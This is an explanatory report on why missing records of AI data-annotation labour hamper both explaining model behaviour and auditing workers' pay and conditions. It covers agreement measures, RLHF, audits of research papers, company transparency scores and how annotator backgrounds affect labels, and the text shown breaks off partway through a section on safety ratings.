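# Why missing records of annotation labour make AI models harder to explain and labour practices harder to audit

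## What is annotation labour, and what is the case for recording it?

Annotation is the work of attaching a label, rating, ranking or written answer to data so that developers can train or test a machine-learning model on it. An annotator might mark the pedestrians in a photograph, decide whether a comment counts as hate speech, or choose the better of two chatbot replies. The company or research team that orders the annotation is the client. Companies very often buy this work through a vendor, which is a firm or platform between the client and the annotators.

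An annotation record documents who labelled the data, how the vendor recruited them, which written guidelines they followed, what they earned and under what conditions, and how their answers were checked and combined. Researchers have called for such records because, they argue, nobody can properly explain a model's behaviour without knowing where its labels came from, or check whether companies treated the annotators fairly without facts about pay, hours and contracts.

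### The work and the employers

The most common kind of annotation is labelling images and text. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three crowd platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, and found labelling projects at all four. Outlining the objects in a single image took around an hour, while other tasks asked only for a quick choice between "male", "female" and "other" for a face in a box. Workers also rated search results and reviewed posts that an algorithm had flagged. One social media company had workers pose as an automated assistant and answer users from a prepared set of facts.

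Chatbots have created more of this work. Annotators rank a model's answers and write answers for it to imitate. Others sort violent and sexual material so that a model can learn to recognise it. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote to the US president about this work in May 2024. They described being paid less than $2 an hour to watch murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day.

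Terms of employment vary as much as the tasks. On a crowd platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, clients post small, priced tasks and people do them from home, usually as independent contractors. Outsourcing firms have offices, team leaders and managers. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang visited two of these firms in 2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers on steady salaries with benefits. Their pay of $1.70 an hour was the legal minimum and left them well below the poverty line. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants, whom it paid by the picture.

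Clients also hire experts, such as doctors to label medical data or lawyers to check legal answers. Experts' pay varies. In one comparison by Privacy International, expert Finnish speakers earned $23 an hour and expert Bulgarian writers earned $5.64.

### One comment, from request to model

Gonzalo, a platform worker whom Miceli and Posada interviewed about a task on hateful speech, gave the example of a social media comment that reads "kick the latinos out". His account stops at the review of the work, but fieldwork on other projects covers the remaining steps.

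A client that wants software to filter hateful posts, such as a social media company, writes guidelines for annotators. One set that Miceli and Posada reproduce offers two labels, "Hate Speech" and "None". "Hate Speech" covers only references to hate groups and hostility or violence toward people because of a "protected attribute", a notion that clients took from US law. A vendor then finds the annotators. Some vendors pass part of a large job on to other firms, which puts another company between the client and the annotator.

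On a plain reading, the guideline wording above covers the comment. But Gonzalo had learned on a similar task that clients have their own parameters. They would not regard such a sentence as hateful, even though a Latino reader would take it differently, and they mark annotators wrong for labelling it hateful. An annotator who needs the money has good reason to answer as the client would. Several of the task texts that Miceli and Posada collected included warnings that people who gave poor answers would lose their access and their pay. Clients can also change a task before they update its instructions. In one task on adult content, the client began with images and then sent videos under the old instructions, which some workers could not tell how to apply.

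Next, a reviewer accepts or rejects the label. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, told Miceli and colleagues that a doubtful case goes from the annotator to the reviewer, then to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and then to a contact person at the client, who makes the final decision. On an earlier project, she had been certain of her labels until the client rejected them, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

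Suppose three people labelled the comment and two chose "None". Combining several answers into one label is called aggregation. Under a majority vote, the dataset will hold a single "None". (A dataset that keeps all three answers, usually under pseudonymous identifiers, has disaggregated labels.) The client trains its filter on many thousands of such pairs of text and label, and the filter lets similar comments through.

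Miceli and colleagues found that nobody at the firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia recorded who had taken part in these decisions or what criteria they had used. Different information can be lost at each step.

| Step | Facts that disappear unless somebody writes them down |
|---|---|
| The client writes the request | The product it has in mind; why it chose these categories; whose law or custom defines "hate" |
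| The vendor recruits | The annotators' country, first language and background; their contract and rate of pay; any subcontractor |
| The annotator labels | The version of the guidelines in force; the time allowed and the time taken; any doubts |
| The reviewer decides | The annotator's original answer; who overruled it and why; whether the annotator still got paid |
| Somebody aggregates the answers | How many people answered; how they split; the rule for combining them |
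| The client trains the model | Which batches of labels went into which version of the model |

### Measuring agreement

Clients and researchers often judge labels by inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often annotators give the same answer, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two people who answer "None" nearly every time will agree a great deal even if neither reads the comments. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as follows:

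alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1, which we can read as "None" and "Hate Speech". They differ on four of the ten items, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Between them they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. The expected disagreement is the probability that two of those twenty answers, drawn at random, would differ, which is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, so although Meg and Owen agree on 60 percent of the items, they do hardly better than chance.

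*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives a common rule of thumb that researchers should not draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.667, and that an alpha of 0.80 counts as evidence of reliability. It also warns that reliable labels can still be wrong, because people may share a biased reading. This could happen in Gonzalo's task, because annotators who have all learned the client's taste will agree with one another, and alpha will be high.

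A low alpha is no easier to interpret. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) acknowledges that one number cannot give full information about the sources of disagreement, such as the annotators' subjectivity or the ambiguity of the items. Telling these sources apart requires the individual answers and some facts about the people who gave them.

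### Human feedback on chatbots

Developers of chatbots rely on a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and RLHF then pushes it toward the kinds of answers that people prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps:

1. Annotators rank alternative answers from the model by some criterion, for example which is less harmful.
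2. Where several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer aggregates their rankings.
3. From these rankings, known as preference data, the developer builds a reward model, which is a second model that can give any answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether "kick the latinos out" is hateful, and an annotator prefers the reply that calls it a political opinion. That choice slightly changes the reward model, which then scores answers to questions the annotator never saw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the preferences without a separate reward model, but they still depend on the same human choices.

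Developers have to decide which annotators to select, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their answers. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these decisions, or none, and argues that the right decisions depend on the annotators' role. If annotators merely extend the designers' judgment to new cases, the designers may overrule Gonzalo whenever they like. If they provide evidence of what a community finds offensive, Gonzalo's dissent is part of that evidence. Coyne also considers a third role, in which annotators have some authority as representatives of the public and a developer who disagrees with them still has a reason to comply. High agreement is a strange goal when annotators are supposed to represent a divided population, though it is sensible when they stand in for the designers. An outsider who sees neither the instructions nor the selection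 method has little basis for deciding which role the annotators had.

### The argument in two chains

One argument for recording annotation labour is that explaining a model's behaviour requires the record. The argument has three premises: labels depend on who gives them and under what conditions, models trained on those labels learn that dependence, and without a record nobody can trace the resulting behaviour back to those people and conditions.

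The argument from auditing is about the workers and would hold even if their circumstances had no effect on any model. A labour audit checks actual pay, hours, safety and contracts against a stated standard, so it requires facts about pay, hours and the employer. In annotation, those facts are scattered among clients, vendors and workers, or companies withhold them. An auditor cannot check working conditions without a record that brings these facts together.

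Researchers who accept the argument from explanation emphasise different facts. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a study of research papers on language technology, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) stress the annotators themselves, because the results of a study of sexism or hate speech may depend on their social and ideological positions. Miceli and colleagues object that earlier research put too much weight on the annotator's subjectivity and too little on the client's power to impose a reading. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, reached a similar view of the Indian industry after interviewing 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 machine-learning practitioners. If the client's standard decides the label, the guidelines and review history will explain much more about why the comment was labelled "None" than a list of the annotators' ages and nationalities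 will. Both views may be right for different tasks, since some guidelines leave far more room for personal judgment than others.

An auditor who knew only the price of each annotation task would miss the unpaid time that lowers workers' real earnings. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites a 2015 estimate that crowd workers spend 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every hour of paid work. That would reduce a nominal wage of $2 an hour to about $1.54. It can also be hard to identify the employer. Privacy International recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan annotators on a platform called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large data company whose clients included OpenAI and Meta. Some worked on projects with code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst" and could not say what the labels were for.

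A record that helps explain a model may be useless for auditing labour practices, and vice versa. Disaggregated labels, for example, don't show what annotators were paid. Payslips do, but they don't explain the labels. Some records serve both purposes. *Whose Ground Truth?* notes that rejected work often results from unclear instructions, and that workers are not paid for it. A log of rejections would help both an auditor looking for lost wages and an engineer who wants to know what the annotators had learned to avoid.

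The demand for records grew out of two lines of research. Around 2018, machine-learning researchers began to propose standard forms for describing a dataset's origin, contents and purpose, including Datasheets for Datasets and Data Statements. Meanwhile, sociologists and others were studying the people who label the data. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) joined the two by proposing that companies document how data is produced as well as the finished dataset. They spent two and a half years with outsourcing firms in Argentina and Bulgaria, where they held 33 interviews and five design workshops. The workers there wanted documents that described the task, the team and the payment, and let them send comments back to the client. The research institute DAIR now combines the two causes in *Documentation & accountability*, which calls for careful documentation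 and an end to the exploitation of data workers.

### Three ways for a record to be missing

Sometimes nobody kept a record. If the reviewer changed Gonzalo's label and the software overwrote the original, no law or request can recover it. Only the people running the project while the work was going on could have prevented the loss.

In other cases, a company has a record but keeps it private. Miceli and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements before the firms they visited let them in. One client, which had ordered labels for photographs of damaged cars, asked the researchers not to publish its labels and instructions because it considered them a strategic advantage. A court or regulator could still order the release of such records, or a change of contract could allow it. Until then, outsiders cannot tell a secret record from one that never existed. Similarly, when a research paper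 omits the annotators' pay, readers cannot tell whether its researchers failed to record it or chose not to publish it, which limits what any count of published details can establish.

Finally, a company may publish a statement that no outsider can verify. A reader cannot check "We paid above the local minimum wage" without knowing the country, the hours and the unpaid time. Agreement scores can have the same problem. Anyone can recompute Krippendorff's 0.095, because all twenty of Meg's and Owen's answers are in print, but if a client publishes only its alpha, readers must take it on trust. A longer questionnaire would not change that. An outsider would need the underlying answers, pay data or access to the workers.

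## How much is recorded today?

Outsiders learn about annotation mainly from research papers and what AI companies publish about their models. Language technology researchers now disclose more than they did before 2022, but they rarely describe how they trained their annotators. Large AI companies disclose much less, and one has said it does not know how its suppliers treat the people who label its data. Most of this evidence comes from counting details in published documents, so it measures disclosure rather than record-keeping.

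### Early audits of machine-learning papers

In 2020 Geiger and other researchers audited papers that had trained models on Twitter posts, checking for 13 facts, including who had labelled the posts and how many people had labelled each one. *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) summarises that audit and extends it to other fields. Among the Twitter papers with newly labelled data, about 75 percent gave some information about the labellers, 55 percent gave the number of labellers and 11 percent released the data. None reported how much crowd workers were paid.

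The 2021 audit covered 200 papers from 2013 to 2018, spanning the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. The team drew them at random from almost 26,000 papers on supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A research scientist and six students answered up to 15 questions about each paper, with at least four people reading each paper independently. They then discussed their disagreements and returned to the disputed papers a month or more later.

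Of the 200 papers, 141 presented a new classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The team concluded that 103 of these relied on human judgment, but had to infer this for 39 of them because the text never made clear whether a person or a program had produced the labels. Only 45 papers appeared to include new human labels, and the team asked its remaining questions about those 45.

| Question | Papers with an answer, out of 45 |
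|---|---|
| Who labelled the data? | 26 (58%) |
| What instructions did they have? | 23 (51%) |
| How many people took part? | 16 (36%) |
| How many people labelled each item? | 14 (31%) |
| What did they receive in return? | 14 (31%) |
| How did the researchers train them? | 7 (16%) |
| Where can a reader find the labelled data? | 5 (11%) |

No paper in the sample reported paying its labellers. Of the 14 papers that described compensation, ten reported that the labellers received authorship, and four that they were volunteers or worked for nothing. Twenty-one papers described instructions in the form of a document or video with definitions or examples, and two made clear that the labellers had seen only the question itself.

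Some researchers described their categories well but gave no details about the annotators. In studies of land use, for example, they cited an established classification scheme without saying who had applied it to the aerial photographs. A reader could look up the scheme's definition of "wetland" but couldn't tell whether a geographer or a first-year student had decided which photographs showed one.

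Forty-five papers are too few to rank the disciplines, and Geiger and colleagues found no significant difference between the three broad areas. On an average question, their own labellers all gave the same initial answer for only 48 percent of papers. Most of the disagreements arose because someone had overlooked a detail in a long text, which discussion could correct.

### Language research from 2018 to 2025

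Kunilovskaya and colleagues published a much larger audit in June 2026. They counted annotation tasks instead of papers, because one paper may involve several tasks with different annotators, such as crowd workers who write summaries and experts who rate them. Their data cover 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers, all from conferences and a journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language processing.

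The team found candidate papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". Google's language model Gemini-3.1-Pro then read each paper in full and filled in a form with 26 categories, including recruitment, training, pay and the annotators' backgrounds.

To test the method, the researchers hand-coded 72 tasks from 41 papers. At least two people coded each paper separately, and the team then settled their differences. Gemini matched the settled answers 79.9 percent of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606. Two people working separately agreed 79.2 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.585, so Gemini was about as consistent as a person. Both alphas fall below the usual minimum of 0.667, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to vague descriptions in the papers.

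The findings on annotators' ages and pay are much more reliable than those on released guidelines. Gemini's alpha was 0.858 for whether a paper gave the annotators' ages and 0.784 for how precisely it stated their pay, but only 0.433 for released guidelines.

Researchers named a source of annotators for 90.4 percent of tasks and gave the number of annotated items for 86.0 percent. They released guidelines for 34.1 percent, stated the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0 percent and described training for 18.7 percent.

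These percentages depend on what counted as reported. Recruitment counted if a paper named a broad group, such as students or crowd workers, so a reader may still not know the annotators' country or contract. The 86.5 percent for expertise includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini judged to need no special knowledge. It found a stated level of expertise for the other 1,245, or 47 percent of all tasks. The figure for training may be too low, because a researcher who wrote that annotators had received no training counted as reporting nothing.

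Kunilovskaya and colleagues also gave each task an overall score:

reporting score = applicable details reported ÷ applicable details

Ten details apply to every task: guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of annotators, number of items, compensation, and any filtering of the finished labels. Others apply only in some cases, such as a measure of agreement, which requires more than one annotator. For subjective topics such as hate speech, the researchers add the annotators' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

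Suppose one annotator sorts 500 sentences by grammatical type, and the paper reports five of the ten applicable details. The task scores 5/10, or 0.5. If the annotator had labelled the sentences for hate speech, fifteen details would apply, and the same five would score 5/15, or about 0.33. The score gives each detail equal weight and ignores the rate of pay, so "annotators were paid" counts as much as an exact hourly wage. This makes a high score poor evidence that anyone could check the wages.

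The search terms may have favoured papers that treat annotation as important, in which case reporting across the whole field would be worse than in the sample. To check this, the team drew 3,000 papers at random from the same venues and years and found annotation in 1,085 of them. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points. A few gaps were much larger, up to 18 points, but neither sample was consistently higher.

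A 2023 paper by Haber and others, quoted by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, shows that a fuller account is possible. Haber's team hired 14 annotators through the freelance platform Upwork to label 15,000 comments for online attacks. The team listed the annotators' nationalities, ethnicities, languages, ages and genders. It also reported that three people labelled each comment and that all three agreed on whether it was an attack in 49.4 percent of cases.

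### Changes after 2021

Reporting improved on most points between the first and second halves of the period, as the following shares of tasks show.

| Detail in the paper | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No information on pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| A specific amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
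| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Reporting on pay has improved, but by less than the first row suggests. Tasks that people did for free, often because the researchers labelled their own data, count as having information on pay, and these rose from 9.0 to 15.3 percent of all tasks. Tasks reported as paid rose from 28.5 to 48.0 percent, but the share of paid tasks with a stated amount hardly changed, from 64 to 66 percent.

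A specific amount may not reveal a wage, because Gemini counted prices per task and lump sums as specific amounts, as well as hourly rates.

The workforce in these studies changed too. The share of tasks done by crowd workers fell from 46.7 percent in the earlier period to 25.0 percent in the later one, while the share done by other named groups, such as students and hired experts, rose from 32.2 to 53.1 percent. Some of the apparent progress may come from this shift. For example, reporting of education rose from 22.2 to 47.0 percent, but Gemini was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper described the annotators as experts.

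Papers still rarely describe annotators' backgrounds, even where this information is most relevant. Researchers reported annotators' political orientation for 15 of the 2,667 tasks. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, stance and humour did not score consistently better than the rest, and fewer than 35 percent of them stated whether the annotators were native speakers.

Researchers also record little about how annotators disagreed. For about three-quarters of tasks, they described no method of resolving disagreements. They used a majority vote for 336 tasks and kept the spread of answers as the final label for only 14.

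### The 2022 checklist

In 2022 the ACL introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks researchers about their data, annotation and ethics when they submit a paper. Scores in the table were already rising before then, so later papers would probably have scored higher even without the checklist.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tried to separate the checklist from the existing trend with an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to the scores before an event and asks whether they jump or change direction afterwards. Their model has this form:

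score = a + b × year + c × after + d × (year × after)

Here "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. The yearly improvement before the checklist is b. If we count the years from 2022, c is the size of any sudden jump and d is the change in the yearly improvement. A checklist that quickly changed researchers' habits should produce a large positive c, and one that worked gradually should produce a positive d.

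The researchers found a modest upward shift in 2022 and slower improvement afterwards, but no evidence of a substantial immediate effect. One possible reason is that the checklist put into writing what many researchers had already begun to do. It was also based on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so some researchers may have changed their habits a year early.

A change in the kinds of papers published does not fully explain the slowdown. Papers in which people rate model output became much more common after 2022, and these have always scored lower. However, scores levelled off at about the same time for these papers and for papers that build datasets.

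The checklist may still have helped the conferences where papers had scored lower. Papers at EMNLP, one of the large conferences, scored fairly well throughout. Those at two others, ACL and NAACL, started much lower but had nearly caught up by 2022, and all three stayed at similar levels afterwards. The analysis cannot show what would have happened without the checklist, because it covers only four years on each side of the change, starting dates differed between conferences, and there was no comparison group. It does give good reason to doubt that asking the questions was enough to produce complete answers.

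### When people rate models

The gap between the two kinds of study is large and lasted throughout the period. Researchers who build a dataset tend to describe its annotators, perhaps because the dataset is their main product. Those who ask people to judge a model's output more often leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the purpose of the annotation predicted reporting much better than the year of publication did, in a statistical model that included both.

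They suggest that some researchers may be rating the output of their own systems without saying so. A paper's claim that people preferred its new translation system is much weaker if those people designed the system, and readers cannot tell unless the paper identifies them. The problem is growing, because the number of evaluation tasks in the sample rose from 380 in the earlier period to 1,043 in the later one.

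### What AI companies disclose

The ACL papers reveal little about commercial models, whose developers do not have to publish their methods in a journal. The best comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created in 2023. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses.

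*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions of the index. In 2023 the ten companies averaged 37 points, and all were opaque about data labour. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when companies could submit information they had not published before. Human labour was one of the areas where they added the most information, but some of this was several companies stating that they used no such labour.

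The average fell to about 41 in December 2025. This drop does not measure how much disclosure about annotators declined, because the researchers had also rewritten the questions, raised the standard for some answers and added new companies. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report did fall, from 74 percent to 30 percent in a year, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Of the 13 companies in the final index, seven submitted reports and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

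Three of the 2025 questions concern human labour directly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives their full wording:

- What are the five largest sources of new human-generated data, such as an in-house team or a named vendor?
- What instructions does the company give to each source?
- How much do the workers earn, where are they, and what protections do they have?

A company earns the last point if it states workers' pay in dollars or local currency, names any country with at least a quarter of the workers, and describes any labour protections. It also earns the point if it discloses that it does not know this information.

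| Company and model | Sources | Instructions | Pay, place and protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed nothing on any of the three questions. Elsewhere in the report, it said that its training data included information from "human trainers", but didn't describe who they were. OpenAI submitted this report itself, so the zeros probably don't result from the index team overlooking a document. OpenAI may still have the information, since a company that commissions annotation on a large scale presumably has at least contracts and invoices.

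Anthropic was slightly more forthcoming about where its data came from. Its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes the model's training and testing, lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes this passage and gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquires data. The phrase shows that paid people helped produce the data, but it leaves out their employers, countries and wages.

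AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the most informative answer about pay among the four. It told Stanford that an internal team in Israel produced all its new human data and that members of the data team earned between $60,000 and $150,000, depending on their role. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* awards the point but notes that the company listed no specific labour protections. The salary range is too wide to show what an annotator earns, since it may also cover engineers or managers. AI21 also said that its evaluators look for problems such as political bias, conspiracy theories and outdated answers, and that they rewrite poor responses, but it did not publish their instructions.

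IBM earned its three points by stating that it had acquired no new human-generated data. However, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM also lists Scale, which owns Remotasks, among the firms it licenses data from, so people may well have labelled some of that data. The questions about workers cover only data that a company acquires specifically to build its model, so a developer can truthfully answer "not applicable" and still depend on annotators hired by another firm.

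Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, received the labour point for telling Stanford that where it had used data made by other companies' employees, "we are not aware of their data labor practices". Yet Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* describes the annotation work in detail. Annotators ranked the model's answers for helpfulness, accuracy and fit with the user's intent, and received feedback on their early rounds. Others labelled financial risks, coded medical records or divided legal documents into clauses. Writer could therefore describe what it had asked annotators to do, which helps to explain its model, but it could not say what they were paid.

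## Do labels depend on who gives them?

Research papers rarely describe annotators' backgrounds. The omission hardly matters for many tasks, but annotators' beliefs and experiences affect how they label hate speech or judge a chatbot's safety, and demographic groups' labels sometimes differ on average. It is less clear how much a record of age, sex or race would reveal, because they predict an individual's labels poorly.

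### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may label an item differently because one was careless, because the item is unclear, or because they understood it equally well but judged it differently.

Researchers usually look for carelessness in how people worked. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, then dropped 19 of them for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The second criterion could also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe. That is unlikely here, because in-house experts had rated more than 40 percent of the conversations benign and about a fifth extreme, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

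Annotators disagree about unclear items, whoever they are. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) analysed a task in which workers read 20 reviews of fashion items and decided whether the problem was size, fit or neither. The task ran five times with different workers, at least 68 for each review. Agreement was low every time (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.20 and 0.41), yet the majority answers did not differ significantly between rounds. Inel and colleagues suspect that the reviews were ambiguous or the categories overlapped.

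When annotators have a real difference of judgment, it tends to appear consistently across items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction". Such habits aren't random, but they may come from different readings of the instructions as easily as from different beliefs.

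### Five annotators and a majority vote

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva each label five comments about immigrants as "Hate Speech" or "None". The table shows who chose "Hate Speech" in two imaginary versions of the project.

| Comment | Version 1 | Version 2 | Majority label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan, Eva | Ana, Ben | None |
| 2 | Dan, Eva | Ben, Carla | None |
| 3 | Dan, Eva | Carla, Dan | None |
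| 4 | Dan, Eva | Dan, Eva | None |
| 5 | Dan, Eva | Eva, Ana | None |

In version 1, Dan and Eva find every comment hateful and are outvoted every time. They are 40 percent of the team, but the finished dataset contains only five "None" labels and doesn't record their view. In version 2, different people dissent on different comments, as might happen if the comments were ambiguous or people were labelling in a hurry, but the finished dataset is identical to the one in version 1.

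Only disaggregated labels would reveal that Dan and Eva are a consistent minority. Vote counts would not, because the vote is three to two on every comment in both versions. Nor would alpha, which depends only on how the answers to each item split. It is −0.2 in both versions, meaning that the annotators agree less than chance would predict. Hiring more people wouldn't help either if 40 percent of them shared Dan and Eva's view. Even with disaggregated labels, a reader would need to know something about Dan and Eva to guess at their reasons.

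### Beliefs, identity and toxic comments

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English, a dialect that toxicity filters often mistakenly flag as toxic. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs. The results for the anti-Black posts included the following.

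| Annotators' characteristic | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Stronger belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| More conservative politics | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Black compared with white | d = 0.30 | not significant |

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.3 corresponds to an r of about 0.15, so beliefs were much more closely related to the ratings than race or gender was. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59.

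Some of the strongest correlations are not very surprising, because the scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether a person denies that racial inequality exists. Someone who denies it will call fewer posts racist, so the correlation partly compares two expressions of one opinion. For the first study, Sap and colleagues also chose posts that clearly belonged to one category. In a second study, designed to resemble ordinary annotation, 173 people labelled 571 posts, with six people for each post. Racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but fewer of the other associations were significant.

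More conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic, so they were not consistently lenient or strict.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people from groups that are often attacked online label comments differently. It used three pools of US raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments, which produced 382,500 annotations.

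The overall differences were small. The odds that the control pool would give a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ raters called a comment toxic 50 percent of the time, the control pool would do so about 49 percent of the time. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between the control pool and African American raters. Those two pools differed more on threats, with an odds ratio of 0.714, but their average threat scores differed by a full point on only 0.5 percent of comments.

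The pools disagreed much more on individual comments. For about 12 percent of comments, the average toxicity scores of the control pool and each of the other pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Sometimes the control pool gave the harsher rating and sometimes the other pool did, so these differences largely cancelled out in the overall figures. Of the comments with large gaps, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those where the averages matched exactly. Some gaps of this size would arise by chance between any two sets of five raters, but chance alone would not explain why they were more common on comments that mentioned identity groups.

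The vendor had also screened the raters with 50 questions and picked the highest scorers from those who got at least 75 percent right. The questions avoided ambiguous examples about the two groups, but the screening probably still selected people who judged toxicity in similar ways, so an unscreened pool might have disagreed more.

### A disputed result on offensiveness

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. They recruited samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race, and gave them four tasks. In one, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5.

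Compared with Asian participants, Black participants rated comments 0.18 points higher and Hispanic participants rated them 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

Pei and Jurgens's analysis accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators rating more harshly than others. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis, adding only a personal baseline for each annotator, and every significant demographic effect disappeared.

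The estimates barely changed. The gap between Black and Asian participants went from 0.183 to 0.187 points, but its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The original model had in effect treated each of the 13,036 ratings as independent evidence about demographic groups. But 50 ratings from one unusually harsh 62-year-old provide little evidence about other people of that age. The study had only 262 people to compare, and each group included only some of them.

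With the larger standard error, the plausible range for the gap is about −0.13 to 0.50 points, so the data are consistent with no difference or with a difference of half a point. Maurer and colleagues corrected an overconfident result, but they did not show that race and age have no effect.

They also analysed three other datasets on harmful language, for a total of more than 205,000 annotations by over 8,000 people. Their method pushes small and uncertain effects toward zero, so it finds only the clearest ones. In POPQUORN and a dataset on hate speech, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but combinations did. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

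In a third dataset, with annotators from several countries, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators into two equal groups and analysed each separately. In both groups, people who cared more about protecting others from harm rated comments differently from those who cared less, but only about half of the clear effects appeared in both groups. So a demographic pattern in one group of annotators may be absent from another with nearly the same make-up.

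In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of an annotator's toxicity rating were whether they were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are so similar to the rating that they explain little about its causes.

### Safety ratings and chatbot preferences

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 unreliable raters, which left 104 ratings of each of the 350 conversations. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any question marked the conversation as unsafe. Raters in India and the US rated a separate set of 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item.

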